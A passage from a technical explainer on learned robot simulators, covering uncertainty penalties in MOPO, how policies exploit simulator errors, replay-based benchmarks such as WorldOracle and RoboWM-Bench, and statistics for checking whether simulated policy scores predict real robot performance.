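Here $u$ estimates how wrong the model may be in state $s$ after action $a$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If $u$ is never smaller than the true error and $\lambda$ is large enough, the penalised score is a lower bound on the real one. The policy can still enter unfamiliar states if the expected reward outweighs the penalty.

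The true error is unknown in practice, so MOPO estimates it. Each of its networks predicts an average and a spread, and the estimate, $u$, is the largest of these spreads. Yu's group acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that other methods penalise the largest disagreement between any two networks.

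Both kinds of penalty can miss an error that all the networks share. In the earlier example of the fast slide, all the networks could extend the recorded curve in a straight line and predict the same stopping distance. The penalty would then be close to zero even though the prediction is 17 centimetres short.

Yu and colleagues compared MOPO with an unpenalised version of the method on 12 simulated walking and hopping datasets. The penalty raised the average score on 11 of them, often by less than the variation between training runs. It made the clearest difference in a task where a four-legged robot had to run at a 30-degree angle after training on data that showed it running straight ahead. The penalised policy scored 2,531 and the unpenalised one scored 14.

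The exception was a hopping dataset that included many runs by an expert. There the penalised policy scored 24 and the unpenalised one 56, while imitating the recordings scored 112. MOPO also scored lower than some methods without a model on three datasets, each recorded from a single half-trained policy, possibly because they contained too little variety to train a good model. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a range of policies, from cautious to bold, instead of fixing one penalty, and selects among them state by state once the robot can collect data again.

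### Collecting new data and retraining

The most direct defence is to let the policy fail in reality and learn from the recording:

1. Train the policy in the current simulator.
2. Run it on the real robot and record what happens.
3. Add the recordings to the training data, paying particular attention to runs that the simulator predicted wrongly.
4. Retrain the simulator and return to the first step.

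If the policy closes the gripper beside the block, the new recording shows the block staying on the table. After retraining on that recording, the simulator should predict the same result instead of a false success. MBPO includes this loop of recording and retraining, and Ha and Schmidhuber recommend one for tasks where random actions reach only a small part of the environment.

Each round requires real runs of a policy that may behave dangerously, and the next policy may exploit a different error. The loop also corrects optimistic errors more readily than pessimistic ones. If the simulator wrongly shows a bad grasp succeeding, the policy tries it, and its failure on the real robot reveals the error. But if the simulator wrongly shows a good grasp slipping, the policy avoids it, and the robot may never collect the recording needed to correct the prediction. Deliberately varied actions, such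 as the robot play in PlayWorld, reduce this second problem.

### Keeping long video rollouts stable

Long rollouts are especially hard for video simulators trained only on real past frames. In *Persistent Robot World Models*, Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues (2026) show a bowl dissolving into a blob within seconds. They argue that more training of the same kind would not prevent this, because the training inputs would still never include the model's own mistakes.

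They took an existing robot video model and trained it further on its own output:

1. Start from one real observation and let the model generate between zero and nine short clips, each continuing from the last.
2. From the resulting frames, generate 16 different continuations with the same robot actions.
3. Compare each continuation with what the real cameras recorded.
4. Adjust the model towards the continuations that matched best and away from those that matched worst.

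The training therefore includes both slightly and badly degraded starting frames. On DROID, a large collection of robot recordings, a standard measure of perceived image error for the external cameras was 14% lower than with the strongest earlier model. People preferred the new videos in 80% of blind comparisons. These results concern how closely the videos resemble recorded runs. A policy trained in the model may choose actions that the recordings don't contain, so the results don't show whether it would find fewer exploits.

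Encoders in video world models usually learn only to preserve the image, including details that are hard to forecast. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, Scardecchia and Yang (2026) also trained the encoder to produce latents whose next value is easy to predict from the current latent and the action. They gave the decoder an earlier frame so that the latents did not have to carry every detail of the scene. With the same training budget, image errors in long rollouts and unfamiliar conditions fell by 15 to 24%. The model's assessments of policies also agreed better with real tests. However, they describe long rollouts as a continuing difficulty for video models.

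### Finding and repairing an exploit

Sims's swimming creatures and the policy that made fireballs vanish both earned high scores by doing something impossible, but the cause is easier to find in the swimming simulator. An energy check would expose the twitch, and rerunning the simulation with a shorter time step would help identify the integration method as the cause, which an engineer could then replace. After Sims patched his simulator, evolution found ways of moving that obeyed its laws of physics.

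The cause of the vanishing fireballs lies in the network's weights, so nobody could correct it directly. Ha and Schmidhuber could see which movements triggered the error, but they dealt with it by making every prediction more random. Fixing that error alone would require recording those movements in the actual game, retraining the network and retesting all of it. Exploits are more likely in situations unlike the recordings, so data coverage at least suggests where to look for them.

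Faults in hand-coded physics can also be hard to fix. Lehman and colleagues describe a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms that placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their energy model to forbid this, but the next search violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. Some patches also avoid a fault without removing it. In the soft-robot simulator, Cheney's team increased the damping on the ground, changed how the program chose its time step, and raised the minimum body size. The last change excluded the smallest bodies but didn't correct how the simulator handled them.

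## Comparing predictions with recorded robot runs

An engineer can look for a simulator's errors before a policy exposes them. She gives the simulator the starting point and commands from a recorded robot run, then compares the predicted outcome with the real one. This is called *open-loop replay* because the commands are fixed in advance and don't change in response to what happens in the simulation. It works on both learned and hand-coded simulators, since it needs only their inputs and outputs.

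### Replay with positions and speeds

For a simulator that reports positions and speeds, the engineer sets it to a recorded state, feeds it the next $h$ recorded commands, and measures how far the predicted state is from the recorded one. Over $N$ recorded clips, the root-mean-square replay error is

$$E(h) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|\hat x_{i,h} - x_{i,h}\big\|_W^2},$$

where $\hat x_{i,h}$ is the predicted state of clip $i$ after $h$ steps, $x_{i,h}$ is the recorded one, and the weights $W$ put metres and degrees on a common scale. Sobanbabu and colleagues minimised nearly the same quantity to calibrate the Go2, but a test needs new clips.

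The error depends on the length of the replay, so it means little unless that length is given. Suppose the simulated friction coefficient is 0.30, the real one is 0.20, and the gripper releases the wooden block at 1 metre per second. The simulated block is 5 millimetres behind the real one after a tenth of a second, 44 millimetres behind after three tenths, and 85 millimetres behind when both have stopped.

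Even a perfect simulator would not bring the error to zero, because a real robot never repeats a run exactly. Measuring that variation requires many recordings of the same motion, as in the motion-capture tests of physics engines.

Replay can also be a harsher test of a simulator than normal use. If the simulated block is a centimetre too far left when the gripper closes, the recorded grasp may miss it, whereas a policy receiving observations from the simulation would have moved the gripper. After the first serious error, replay mostly measures the consequences of that error.

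### Why pixel comparisons mislead

A simulator that outputs video reports no positions. The simplest substitute is to compare the predicted and recorded images pixel by pixel, usually with PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio). For brightness values between 0 and 1, it is

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{MSE}},$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the pixels.

Suppose the real gripper lifts the block, but the simulator leaves it on the table. If the block fills 1% of the image, the simulator gets about 2% of the pixels wrong, half where it shows the block and half where the block should be. If these pixels are typically off by 0.5, the MSE is 0.005 and the PSNR is 23. A second simulator shows the lift correctly but makes the whole image 0.1 too bright. Its MSE is 0.01 and its PSNR is 20, so the simulator with the wrong outcome scores better on both measures.

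### A benchmark built on replay

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests learned simulators by replay and measures the arm, the objects and the outcome separately. Its test set contains 335 real episodes, almost ten hours in all. Of these, 235 show robots and 100 show human hands. People operated the robots by remote control in 175 episodes, and a π0.5 policy controlled the two-armed AgiBot G2 in the other 60. The tasks are picking up fruit, hanging a towel, pouring coloured water and opening or closing drawers.

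An episode directed by a person lasts about two minutes and contains several attempts, about 40% of which fail. For example, the gripper may close on nothing or spill the water. These failures are essential to the test because if 95% of the recorded grasps succeeded, a simulator that always showed success would predict 95% of the outcomes correctly. Duan and colleagues also recorded 1,779 training episodes on the AgiBot G2, in which about 20% of the attempts failed or were suboptimal.

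The benchmark scores each predicted video on up to four measures, from 0 to 100.

- *Outcome.* GPT-5.5, which accepts images as well as text, looks at the last real frame of each attempt and writes short statements about it, for example that an apple is in a certain basket. It then judges whether each statement is true of the predicted frame. The score is the average share of true statements.
- *Alignment.* An image-recognition network finds small patches of the arm and objects in the real frame and looks for matching patches in the predicted one. The score is $A = 100\,q_d\,q_c^3$, where $q_d$ falls from 1 to 0 as the typical displacement grows from 30 to 150 pixels, and $q_c$ expresses confidence in the match. A confident match that is 90 pixels off therefore scores 50.
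- *Appearance.* Three measures of image similarity, including PSNR, compare only the regions around the arm and the objects, so the background cannot hide an error.
- *Agreement across cameras.* For models that produce several views, this measures whether the arm is in the right place in all of them.

In a study with 119 participants, people chose the same video of a pair as the relevant measure in 88 to 93% of comparisons.

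### Arms and objects

The comparison covered seven models. Five were tested on the robots and three on human hands, with Cosmos 3 in both groups. The table gives results for the human-operated AgiBot G2 episodes. The first number in each cell covers the first 30 seconds, and the second covers the full two minutes.

| Model | Outcome | Alignment | Average of outcome, alignment and appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
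| IRASim | 55.6 → 42.1 | 54.0 → 37.6 | 49.2 → 35.0 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 → 38.3 | 57.1 → 29.4 | 49.6 → 30.4 |
| DreamDojo | 53.3 → 38.0 | 54.0 → 18.1 | 50.6 → 27.1 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.1 → 33.4 | 67.4 → 25.3 | 54.0 → 26.6 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 → 60.3 | 81.4 → 73.5 | 73.9 → 63.3 |

The alignment scores combine arm and object results, which are very different. Over the first 30 seconds, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the arm and 45.4 for the objects, while IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1. Every model did better on arms or hands than on objects in every part of the test, probably because the commands almost determine where the arm goes. A model can draw the arm correctly without predicting contact, but it has to predict contact to show whether the fruit moves with the arm.

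Part of the difference comes from the measure itself, because its confidence term lowers the score when few patches match. Under the published formula, an object that covers only four patches can score at most about 8, even in a perfect copy of the recording. In one of the paper's checks, the overall alignment score was 69.9 even though the front-camera frames scored 100 for appearance and the arm was perfectly aligned in every view. But the measure cannot explain the whole gap. Alignment is the average of the arm and object scores, so GE-Sim's 81.4 implies an object score of at least 63 on the same recordings, compared with Cosmos 3's 45.4.

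An outcome score of 53 does not mean that the model predicted about half of the attempts correctly. If a scene contains four pieces of fruit and the robot moves one, a frozen image still makes three of the four statements about the fruit true.

All five models got worse over the full episodes, and their ranking changed. Cosmos 3 was ahead of IRASim for the first minute but behind it from 70 seconds on. Errors grow with time, and one early mistake can also count several times, because a piece of fruit in the wrong place may make a statement false after every later attempt.

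GE-Sim 2.0 clearly leads the table, but the ranking is not independent. Duan and colleagues, who created the benchmark, include staff of AgiBot, which developed GE-Sim 2.0 and the G2 robot, and of NVIDIA, which developed Cosmos 3 and co-developed DreamDojo. Several of them also worked on the ranked models. GE-Sim 2.0 had trained on the G2's close relative, the AgiBot G1, before the benchmark's training began. Its lead over the first 30 seconds was 20 points on the G2 but only about 7 on YAM, a two-armed robot from another maker. Over full YAM episodes, Cosmos 3 had the better outcome score, 62.9 against 49.4. Duan and colleagues acknowledge the difference in prior training and have released the data and code, so other groups can repeat the comparison.

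### Making the arm follow its commands

*Action fidelity* means that the predicted robot moves as commanded. Duan and colleagues suggest that GE-Sim 2.0 does well at this because it receives the commanded gripper positions as drawings in the camera image. But the models they compared differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

*GigaWorld-1* reports a more controlled experiment, which gave the same small video model its commands in different ways and scored how closely the arm's predicted path followed the recorded one. The score was 0.158 without commands and only 0.162 with commands supplied as a compact code. Supplying the commands as image-like maps through a separate network raised it to 0.257, and stacking such maps directly onto the video input raised it to 0.353. Commands can therefore have little effect on a model's predictions even when it receives all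 of them, so action fidelity is worth testing separately.

Drawing a command in the image requires knowing exactly where the camera is, and many robot datasets record this inaccurately. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) corrected the recorded camera positions by lining up the robot's known shape with its image, then measured the distance between the predicted and real gripper in each frame. On AgiBot recordings, the average distance was 7.7 pixels with the original camera data. Correcting the drawings only at test time reduced it to 5.8, and correcting them during training as well reduced it to 4.6.

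Ordinary calibration can therefore reduce this part of a learned simulator's error. A camera position has physical units, so an engineer can measure it and enter a better value without changing the network's weights.

### Which measures agree with human judges

*GigaWorld-1* also introduces WMBench, a benchmark for finding which automatic measures identify a good simulator for testing policies. It is often cited for its 324,000 rollouts, but the paper describes them inconsistently. The abstract describes simulated policy rollouts paired with real executions, while the data section describes short segments of generated video, sampled from the entries of more than 100 teams in a public competition. The organisers chained 20 to 30 segments to make each full episode, which implies roughly 11,000 to 16,000 episodes.

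Three human annotators independently scored each of these full episodes, and a fourth made spot checks. The researchers later trained a vision-language model to imitate the annotators' scores, and its scores matched theirs on 88% of more than 5,000 videos.

The episodes are not replays. A policy watched the predicted images and chose its next action from them, so a wrong outcome could come from a wrong prediction or from actions that differed from those in the real run. The annotators used a four-point scale:

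- 3: the right outcome in a convincing video
- 2: the right outcome in a flawed video
- 1: the wrong outcome in a stable video
- 0: the wrong outcome in a video that breaks down

The table shows how strongly some of the automatic measures correlated with the human scores across the competition entries.

| Automatic measure | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Objects keep their appearance from frame to frame | 0.88 |
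| Perspective, lighting and overlap look right in three dimensions | 0.86 |
| The video follows the instruction | 0.84 |
| Text descriptions of the real and predicted videos match | 0.11 |
| A vision-language model finds the contact physically plausible | −0.11 |
| Textures stay stable | −0.42 |
| The background stays stable | −0.45 |

The two measures of stability give high scores to videos in which nothing moves, as PSNR did in the tests of general video generators. The result for contact is consistent with Khanbayov and Kurban's finding that a vision-language model's ratings were unreliable.

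The high correlations are harder to interpret. The paper concludes that faithful response to actions over long rollouts matters more than short-term realism, yet measures of visual fidelity best predicted the human scores. One reason is that the human score depends partly on image quality. A simulator that predicts half the outcomes correctly in flawless video averages 2 points, the same as one that predicts every outcome correctly in flawed video, though an engineer testing a policy would much prefer the second. The competition entries may also have included many videos that broke down completely. Measures of image quality would identify those, but they may not separate two good simulators that predict different outcomes for a grasp.

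### Carrying out what a video shows

Another test checks whether a robot could perform a task using the motion shown in a generated video. In *RoboWM-Bench*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a video model a photograph and a task, and the model generates a video of a human hand or a robot arm doing the task. Software recovers the motion from the video, and a simulated robot carries it out in a physics engine, sometimes in a reconstruction of a real scene. If the fingers in the video only touch an object and it rises anyway, the simulated gripper fails to lift it.

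Using hand motions from Wan 2.6, the strongest general video model in the test, the simulated robot succeeded in 70% of attempts at putting an object on a plate and 80% at putting one in a drawer. With videos of robot arms, the rates were 20% and 0%. Training another model, Cosmos, on 50 real recordings per task raised its rates with robot videos from 10% to 40% for the plate and from 0% to 20% for the drawer. Most of these rates are based on only about ten attempts each.

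Jiang and colleagues checked both the recovery of motions from video and the simulation of those motions. When they recovered motions from real videos of successful runs, 97% of the hand motions and 96% of the robot motions also succeeded in the simulator. This suggests that motion recovery introduces few errors, though robot arms in generated videos are often distorted, which may make their motion harder to recover than a real arm's. They also replayed ten successful and ten failed real robot runs per task in the reconstructed scenes and report that the outcomes matched. However, physics engines simulate some cloth motions poorly, so a simulated failure to fold a towel may be due to the engine rather than the motion.

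The test also measures something different from replay. The video models received a task but no robot commands, so they could generate any motion that would complete it. A model could pass this test by generating an excellent grasp every time and still be useless as a simulator, because it would generate the same grasp even when the policy's commands would make the robot miss.

### Actions that no robot took

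Replay tests a simulator only on recorded actions. Suppose the recordings include grasps centred on the block and clear misses four centimetres to one side, and the simulator predicts both correctly. A policy may close the gripper two centimetres off centre, where one finger catches the block's edge. The replays are much weaker evidence of accuracy on this grasp for a learned simulator than for a physics engine, which uses the same contact equations in all three cases.

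The 60 policy-controlled episodes in *WorldOracle* widen the range of actions, because a policy hesitates and corrects itself differently from a person. But these actions also came from real runs, and the policy had learned from the benchmark's training recordings. On these episodes, GE-Sim's outcome score was 57.0 and IRASim's was 62.2, each with an uncertainty of about 7 points, which is too large to rank the two.

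*DreamTrue* trains a simulator on altered actions, for which no real video exists. The aim is to reduce hallucinated success, such as a block rising after a missed grasp. The method works as follows:

1. Take a recorded run, shift or rotate the gripper's final position, and compute joint commands that lead there.
2. Let the simulator generate several videos for these commands.
3. Score each video with a second network, which has learned from human labels on about 28,000 generated videos, together with some real ones, to recognise visible defects in the robot, the objects and their contact.
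4. Adjust the simulator towards the videos with fewer defects.

Li and colleagues tested the trained simulator on 160 altered command sequences, with three people judging every video. Before this training, the simulator already followed altered commands more closely than the four other models in the comparison, but 77 of its 160 videos showed implausible contact. After training, 10 did, compared with 12 for GE-Sim 2.0 and 26 for DreamDojo. This test by a different group supports GE-Sim's lead over DreamDojo, but the difference between 10 and 12 is too small to rank the best two.

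The judges could tell whether a video looked plausible, but not whether it showed what would really have happened. If the shifted gripper would have caught the block by its edge, a video of a clean miss is wrong even though it has no visible defect. Li and colleagues acknowledge that when the contact is hidden from the camera, the method may similarly reward a video that looks right but is physically incorrect.

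The test with known outcomes used RoboTwin, a hand-coded simulator, in which four policies made 240 runs. Two learned simulators received the commands recorded from those runs and predicted videos of them. People judged whether each predicted video showed success.

| Learned simulator | Showed success in the 144 failed runs | Showed failure in the 96 successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-World | 26 (18%) | 13 (14%) |
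| DreamTrue | 12 (8%) | 11 (11%) |

The first column directly measures hallucinated success. DreamTrue did better, but the cause is uncertain because it was trained partly on RoboTwin data and the comparison did not include a version without the altered-action training.

RoboTwin, the benchmark in which PhysX made cans fly out of baskets, has its own reality gap. DreamTrue's agreement with RoboTwin shows that it can reproduce the benchmark's outcomes, which may differ from those on a real table. Finding out what a real gripper does two centimetres off centre requires running that grasp on the robot. Ten attempts at each of a few offsets would show roughly where the real gripper starts to miss, and whether the simulated one starts to miss there too.

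## Checking whether simulated scores predict real performance

An engineer who tests policies in simulation usually wants to know how often a policy will succeed on the real robot, or which of several policies will do best. A simulator that gets some grasps wrong may still predict both. Researchers check the predictions by scoring several policies in the simulator and on the robot and comparing the scores.

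### Two measures of agreement

Suppose three policies for picking up the wooden block have these success rates:

| Policy | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The *Pearson correlation* measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. If $s_i$ is the real score of policy $i$, $\hat s_i$ is its simulated score, and $\mu$ and $\hat\mu$ are the averages of the two columns, then

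$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \mu)(\hat s_i - \hat\mu)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \mu)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat s_i - \hat\mu)^2}}.$$

The correlation $r$ is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line and −1 when they lie exactly on a falling line. Here the real scores differ from their average by −0.2, 0 and 0.2, and the simulated scores differ from theirs by −0.2, 0.2 and 0. The top of the fraction is 0.04 and the bottom is 0.08, so $r = 0.5$.

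The *mean maximum rank violation*, or MMRV, measures how costly the simulator's ranking mistakes are. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, the paper behind a set of simulated tests called SIMPLER. For each of the $K$ policies, it takes the largest real difference from any policy that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, and averages the results:

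$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\max_{j \neq i}\; |s_i - s_j|\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[(\hat s_i > \hat s_j) \neq (s_i > s_j)\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The simulator ranks B and C in the wrong order, and their real scores differ by 0.2. A contributes 0 and B and C contribute 0.2 each, so the MMRV is about 0.13.

Both measures can be perfect even when the simulated scores are badly wrong. If the simulator had given 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the correlation would be 1 and the MMRV 0, although every score is 0.3 too high. An engineer could still pick the best policy, but she would expect it to succeed 90% of the time when it actually succeeds 60% of the time. Simulated scores of 0.39, 0.40 and 0.41 also have a correlation of 1, but an engineer relying on them would think the choice of policy hardly matters. The average performance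 gap over the policies reveals both problems.

The measures also depend on which policies are tested. If all the real success rates lie within 5 percentage points of each other, the MMRV cannot exceed 0.05, even if the simulator ranks the policies in reverse. A high correlation is easier to get when the test includes both very bad and very good policies.

### Early results with hand-coded simulators

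In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) ran the same navigation policies in Habitat, a simulator of building interiors, and on a wheeled robot in a laboratory they had scanned in 3D. The correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18 with the simulator settings from a 2019 competition. The policies had learned to slide along simulated walls, taking shortcuts that were impossible in the real room. The researchers raised the correlation to 0.844 by changing the settings.

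This is a kind of calibration that matches simulated scores to real ones, instead of matching motions. It therefore also needs a test on new data, in this case policies that weren't used to choose the settings.

SIMPLER applied the idea to robot arms. It adjusted the simulated arm's controller until the arm moved like the real one, and put photographs of the real scene behind the simulated objects. It reported a strong correlation between simulated and real scores, even though it didn't copy each scene exactly.

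### Letting the policy react to a learned simulator

In *closed-loop evaluation*, the policy uses the frames that the simulator predicts to choose its next action. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) presents an early system of this kind, later called WorldGym. Its video model predicts several frames at a time, and GPT-4o then judges from a sample of the frames whether the policy completed the task.

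The first check compared the learned simulator's scores with those from LIBERO, a hand-coded simulator. The learned simulator scored policies too low when their actions resembled its training data and too high when the actions were unfamiliar, but it ranked the policies correctly.

Such a bias can reverse a ranking in another test. Suppose that in the real world, policy A succeeds 60% of the time with familiar actions, and policy B succeeds 50% of the time with unfamiliar ones. If the simulator scores A 10 points too low and B 10 points too high, it gives A 50% and B 60%, and so ranks B first. The review *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar versions of a policy may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits an error in the simulator.

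WorldGym's comparison with a real robot covers 17 tasks, with 10 starting images for each. Scardecchia and Yang repeated this comparison with three policies in five learned simulators. Each policy ran three times from each starting image, for 40 frames per run, giving 510 simulated runs per policy in each simulator. The real success rates came from an earlier publication by Kim and colleagues.

With only three policies, a random ranking has a one-in-six chance of being right. Scardecchia and Yang therefore compute correlations across the 17 tasks of each policy and across all 51 combinations of policy and task. These provide more data but partly answer a different question, because a simulator can score well by recognising which tasks are hard. This example has two policies and two tasks:

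| Policy and task | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| A, easy task | 80% | 70% |
| B, easy task | 70% | 80% |
| A, hard task | 20% | 10% |
| B, hard task | 10% | 20% |

The correlation over the four rows is 0.95, yet the simulator prefers the wrong policy on both tasks.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, published by Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team in December 2025, describes a much larger real-robot comparison. The team tested eight versions of its own policies on five tasks for a two-armed robot, with more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator was a version of the video model Veo that follows robot actions. The team also edited the starting images to add new objects and backgrounds. It reports that the simulator predicted which policies would do better in both the original and the edited scenes. Since all eight policies came from one developer, the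 result is weaker evidence about policies that behave very differently.

Yin and colleagues argue that earlier work of this kind, including the Veo study, mostly used tasks with little contact and tested whether policies followed instructions. For PlayWorld, the simulator they trained on robot play, they wanted policies that fail in more physical ways, so they trained 18 policies of two kinds on human demonstrations that varied in number and quality. The tasks were putting a carrot or a toy bear into or out of a bowl, stacking and unstacking blocks, and folding and unfolding a towel.

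Each policy made 20 runs on the real robot and 50 in each simulator. PlayWorld's success rates correlated with the real ones at 0.88. For the policies shown, the mix of failures labelled by people was also broadly similar in simulation and reality, which suggests that the scores were not right by coincidence. Simulators trained on human demonstrations or human play predicted the real rates less well, partly because of hallucinated success.

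That correlation applies to policies trained on demonstrations. Yin and colleagues also trained policies inside PlayWorld, which raised success rates on the real robot by up to 65%. However, they observed that if this training went on too long, a policy could keep improving in the simulator while getting worse on the robot, which is called model exploitation. They suggest using real runs to decide when to stop training.

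### Replaying what the policy did

Two studies from October 2026 replay recorded actions instead. Both use RoboArena, a project in which several laboratories run general-purpose policies on real robots, and people record whether each run succeeded.

In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested their simulator HF-WM on six policies. Each policy had run once in each of the same 90 sessions, for 540 runs in total. HF-WM had learned from human videos as well as robot recordings. Like DreamTrue, it had also trained on altered commands to learn what failure looks like. GPT-5 judged success in the predicted videos.

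The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.983, and the MMRV was 0.002. The MMRV was above zero only because the simulator gave the same score to two policies that differed by one success in 90 real trials. The predicted rates were off by 2.4 percentage points on average, so there was no large constant bias.

Lv, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models*, tested a simulator called SkeLAM on seven policies across 15 sessions, for a total of 105 runs. Only nine of these had succeeded on the real robot. People judged the predicted videos by the same criterion as the real runs. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.61, and the average error was 4.8 points.

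They also compared the runs one by one. *Success recall*, the share of real successes that the simulator also showed as successes, was 33%. Together with the other published rates, this implies the following counts:

| | Simulator shows success | Simulator shows failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real success | 3 | 6 |
| Real failure | 7 | 89 |

SkeLAM showed 10 successes, close to the real total of nine, but only three of them were in runs that succeeded in reality. Picking 10 runs at random would have found about one real success. A simulator that always showed failure would have been right in 96 of the 105 runs, compared with 92 for SkeLAM, but it would have been useless for finding a good policy.

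Average success rates can look accurate even when individual predictions are poor, because false successes cancel out missed ones. Suppose a policy succeeds in nine of 90 real runs, and the simulator predicts nine successes, all in different runs. The two success rates match exactly, and if the same thing happens with every policy, the correlation between simulated and real success rates is 1.

This may not have happened with HF-WM, but Tu and colleagues don't report the success recall needed to rule it out. They did test how well HF-WM could compare possible actions within a single run in the LIBERO simulator, after training it further on LIBERO data. At each decision, a π0.5 policy proposed four short action sequences, HF-WM predicted the result of each, and another model picked the most promising. Success across 90 tasks rose only from 27.8% to 30.0%. The gain may have been small because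 the predictions were poor, because the second model judged them badly, or because the four proposals were very similar.

The two studies used different sets of runs and different judges, and neither tested the other's simulator, so they do not show that HF-WM simulates single runs better.

Replay is also easier than predicting a new test. The policy chose its actions while looking at the real scene, so part of the outcome can sometimes be inferred from them. For example, a second grasp attempt may mean that the first one slipped. The simulated and real runs also share starting scenes and actions, and therefore much of the same luck. If a policy succeeds half the time, its success rates in two separate sets of 90 real runs will differ by about 6 points on average. HF-WM's error of 2.4 points is smaller than the average error that even a perfect simulator would have on a fresh set of runs.

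Replay is meant to test the simulator. It saves no robot time, since every simulated run needs a real one first. Lv and colleagues plan to move to closed-loop evaluation, where a prediction error can also change the policy's next decision.

### What a few policies and trials can show

The number of policies limits how much a correlation tells us, however many runs each of them makes. A common approximation, the *Fisher transformation*, gives a 95% interval for the correlation that would appear over many similar policies:

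$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{K-3}}\right).$$

With $K = 6$ and $r = 0.983$, the interval runs from 0.85 to 1.00. In the table, each policy counts as one point in all three studies.

| Study | Policies | Real runs | Method | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | 18 | 360 | Closed loop | 0.88 | 0.69 to 0.95 |
| Tu and colleagues | 6 | 540 | Replay | 0.98 | 0.85 to 1.00 |
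| Lv and colleagues | 7 | 105 | Replay | 0.61 | −0.27 to 0.93 |

The last interval includes zero, so SkeLAM's ranking of the policies may have been no better than chance. Lv and colleagues say that seven policies and nine successes limit this evidence. The first two intervals overlap, so the higher correlation doesn't establish that HF-WM predicts policy scores better than PlayWorld does.

These intervals are rough with so few points. They also assume that the policies resemble a random sample of those the engineer cares about. Policies that share most of their training data may fail in similar ways, so six of them may provide less evidence than six unrelated ones.

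The real scores are uncertain too. A policy that succeeds in 14 of 20 real trials has a measured success rate of 70%, but the 95% interval for its true rate runs from about 46% to 88%. If a second policy succeeds in 10 of 20, the measured difference is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of about 15. If a simulator ranks these two policies in the opposite order, that counts as a mistake in the MMRV, but the order from the real trials may be the wrong one.

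This noise lowers the correlation even for a perfect simulator. Suppose the true success rates of many policies average 50% and have a standard deviation of 25 points. With 20 real and 50 simulated runs per policy, as in the PlayWorld study, a perfect simulator would have a correlation of about 0.91. PlayWorld's 0.88 may therefore be close to the highest correlation possible with that many runs, depending on how widely the true rates of its 18 policies varied. To find out, researchers would need more real runs per policy.

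### When a model judges the videos

With a video simulator, a person or a model has to judge from the images whether the task succeeded. People are slow at this, so many studies use a vision-language model.

The judge's mistakes change the score in a predictable way. If it recognises a share $t$ of the successes and wrongly accepts a share $f$ of the failures, a policy with success rate $p$ in the videos gets the score

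$$q = tp + f(1 - p).$$

With $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, a policy that succeeds 60% of the time scores 58%, one that succeeds 20% of the time scores 26%, and one that succeeds 2% of the time scores about 12%. False acceptances matter most when success is rare, because there are more failures to misjudge. In a set like Lv and colleagues' real runs, with nine successes and 96 failures, this judge would accept about eight successes and ten failures, so more than half of its reported successes would be false.

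If $t$ and $f$ are the same for every policy, the scores still lie on a straight line, so the correlation does not reveal the problem. An engineer who knows both rates can correct the scores with $p = (q - f)/(t - f)$. But the rates may differ between policies. A judge that is given only a few frames might count a block balanced on the rim of a bowl as a success, which would favour a careless policy over one that reliably places the block inside.

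Quevedo and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a judge on videos with known outcomes, some from LIBERO and some from a real robot. They report a very low rate of false acceptances, which they consider especially important for avoiding inflated scores. Generated videos are harder to judge because the gripper may blur or an object may merge with the table. People have to label a sample of the generated videos to measure the judge's errors on them.

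Asking the judge several times helps with only some mistakes. *World-Gymnast* (2026), which trains robot policies inside a learned simulator, takes five verdicts on each run and uses the majority. If each verdict were wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time. But if the frames hide the gap between the fingers and the block, all five verdicts are likely to be wrong.

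WorldGym's published code gives the judge, GPT-4o, only the first, middle and last frames of a 40-frame run. Scardecchia and Yang kept these three frames and the original instructions, but replaced GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5 and asked it three times per run instead of five. These changes can alter the scores even if the simulator and policies stay the same, so scores from the two judges are not directly comparable.

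Scoring errors do more damage if a policy trains on the scores. Yin and colleagues tried using a vision-language model to provide rewards in PlayWorld and found that its false predictions often made training unstable. They instead used a smaller model that they had trained on demonstrations to estimate task progress.

Even a perfect judge can only score what the video shows, so it counts a hallucinated success as a success. Errors can also cancel, so the final success rate may look accurate when the simulator shows too few successes and the judge counts too many failures as successes. The SkeLAM study used human labels, which largely rule out judge error, so its six missed successes probably come from the simulator.

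### Combining real and simulated trials

An engineer can use a simulator's scores without assuming they are right. She runs the policy from the same starting scenes on the robot and in the simulator, and uses the paired scores to measure the simulator's bias. She then subtracts that bias from the average score of many more simulated runs.

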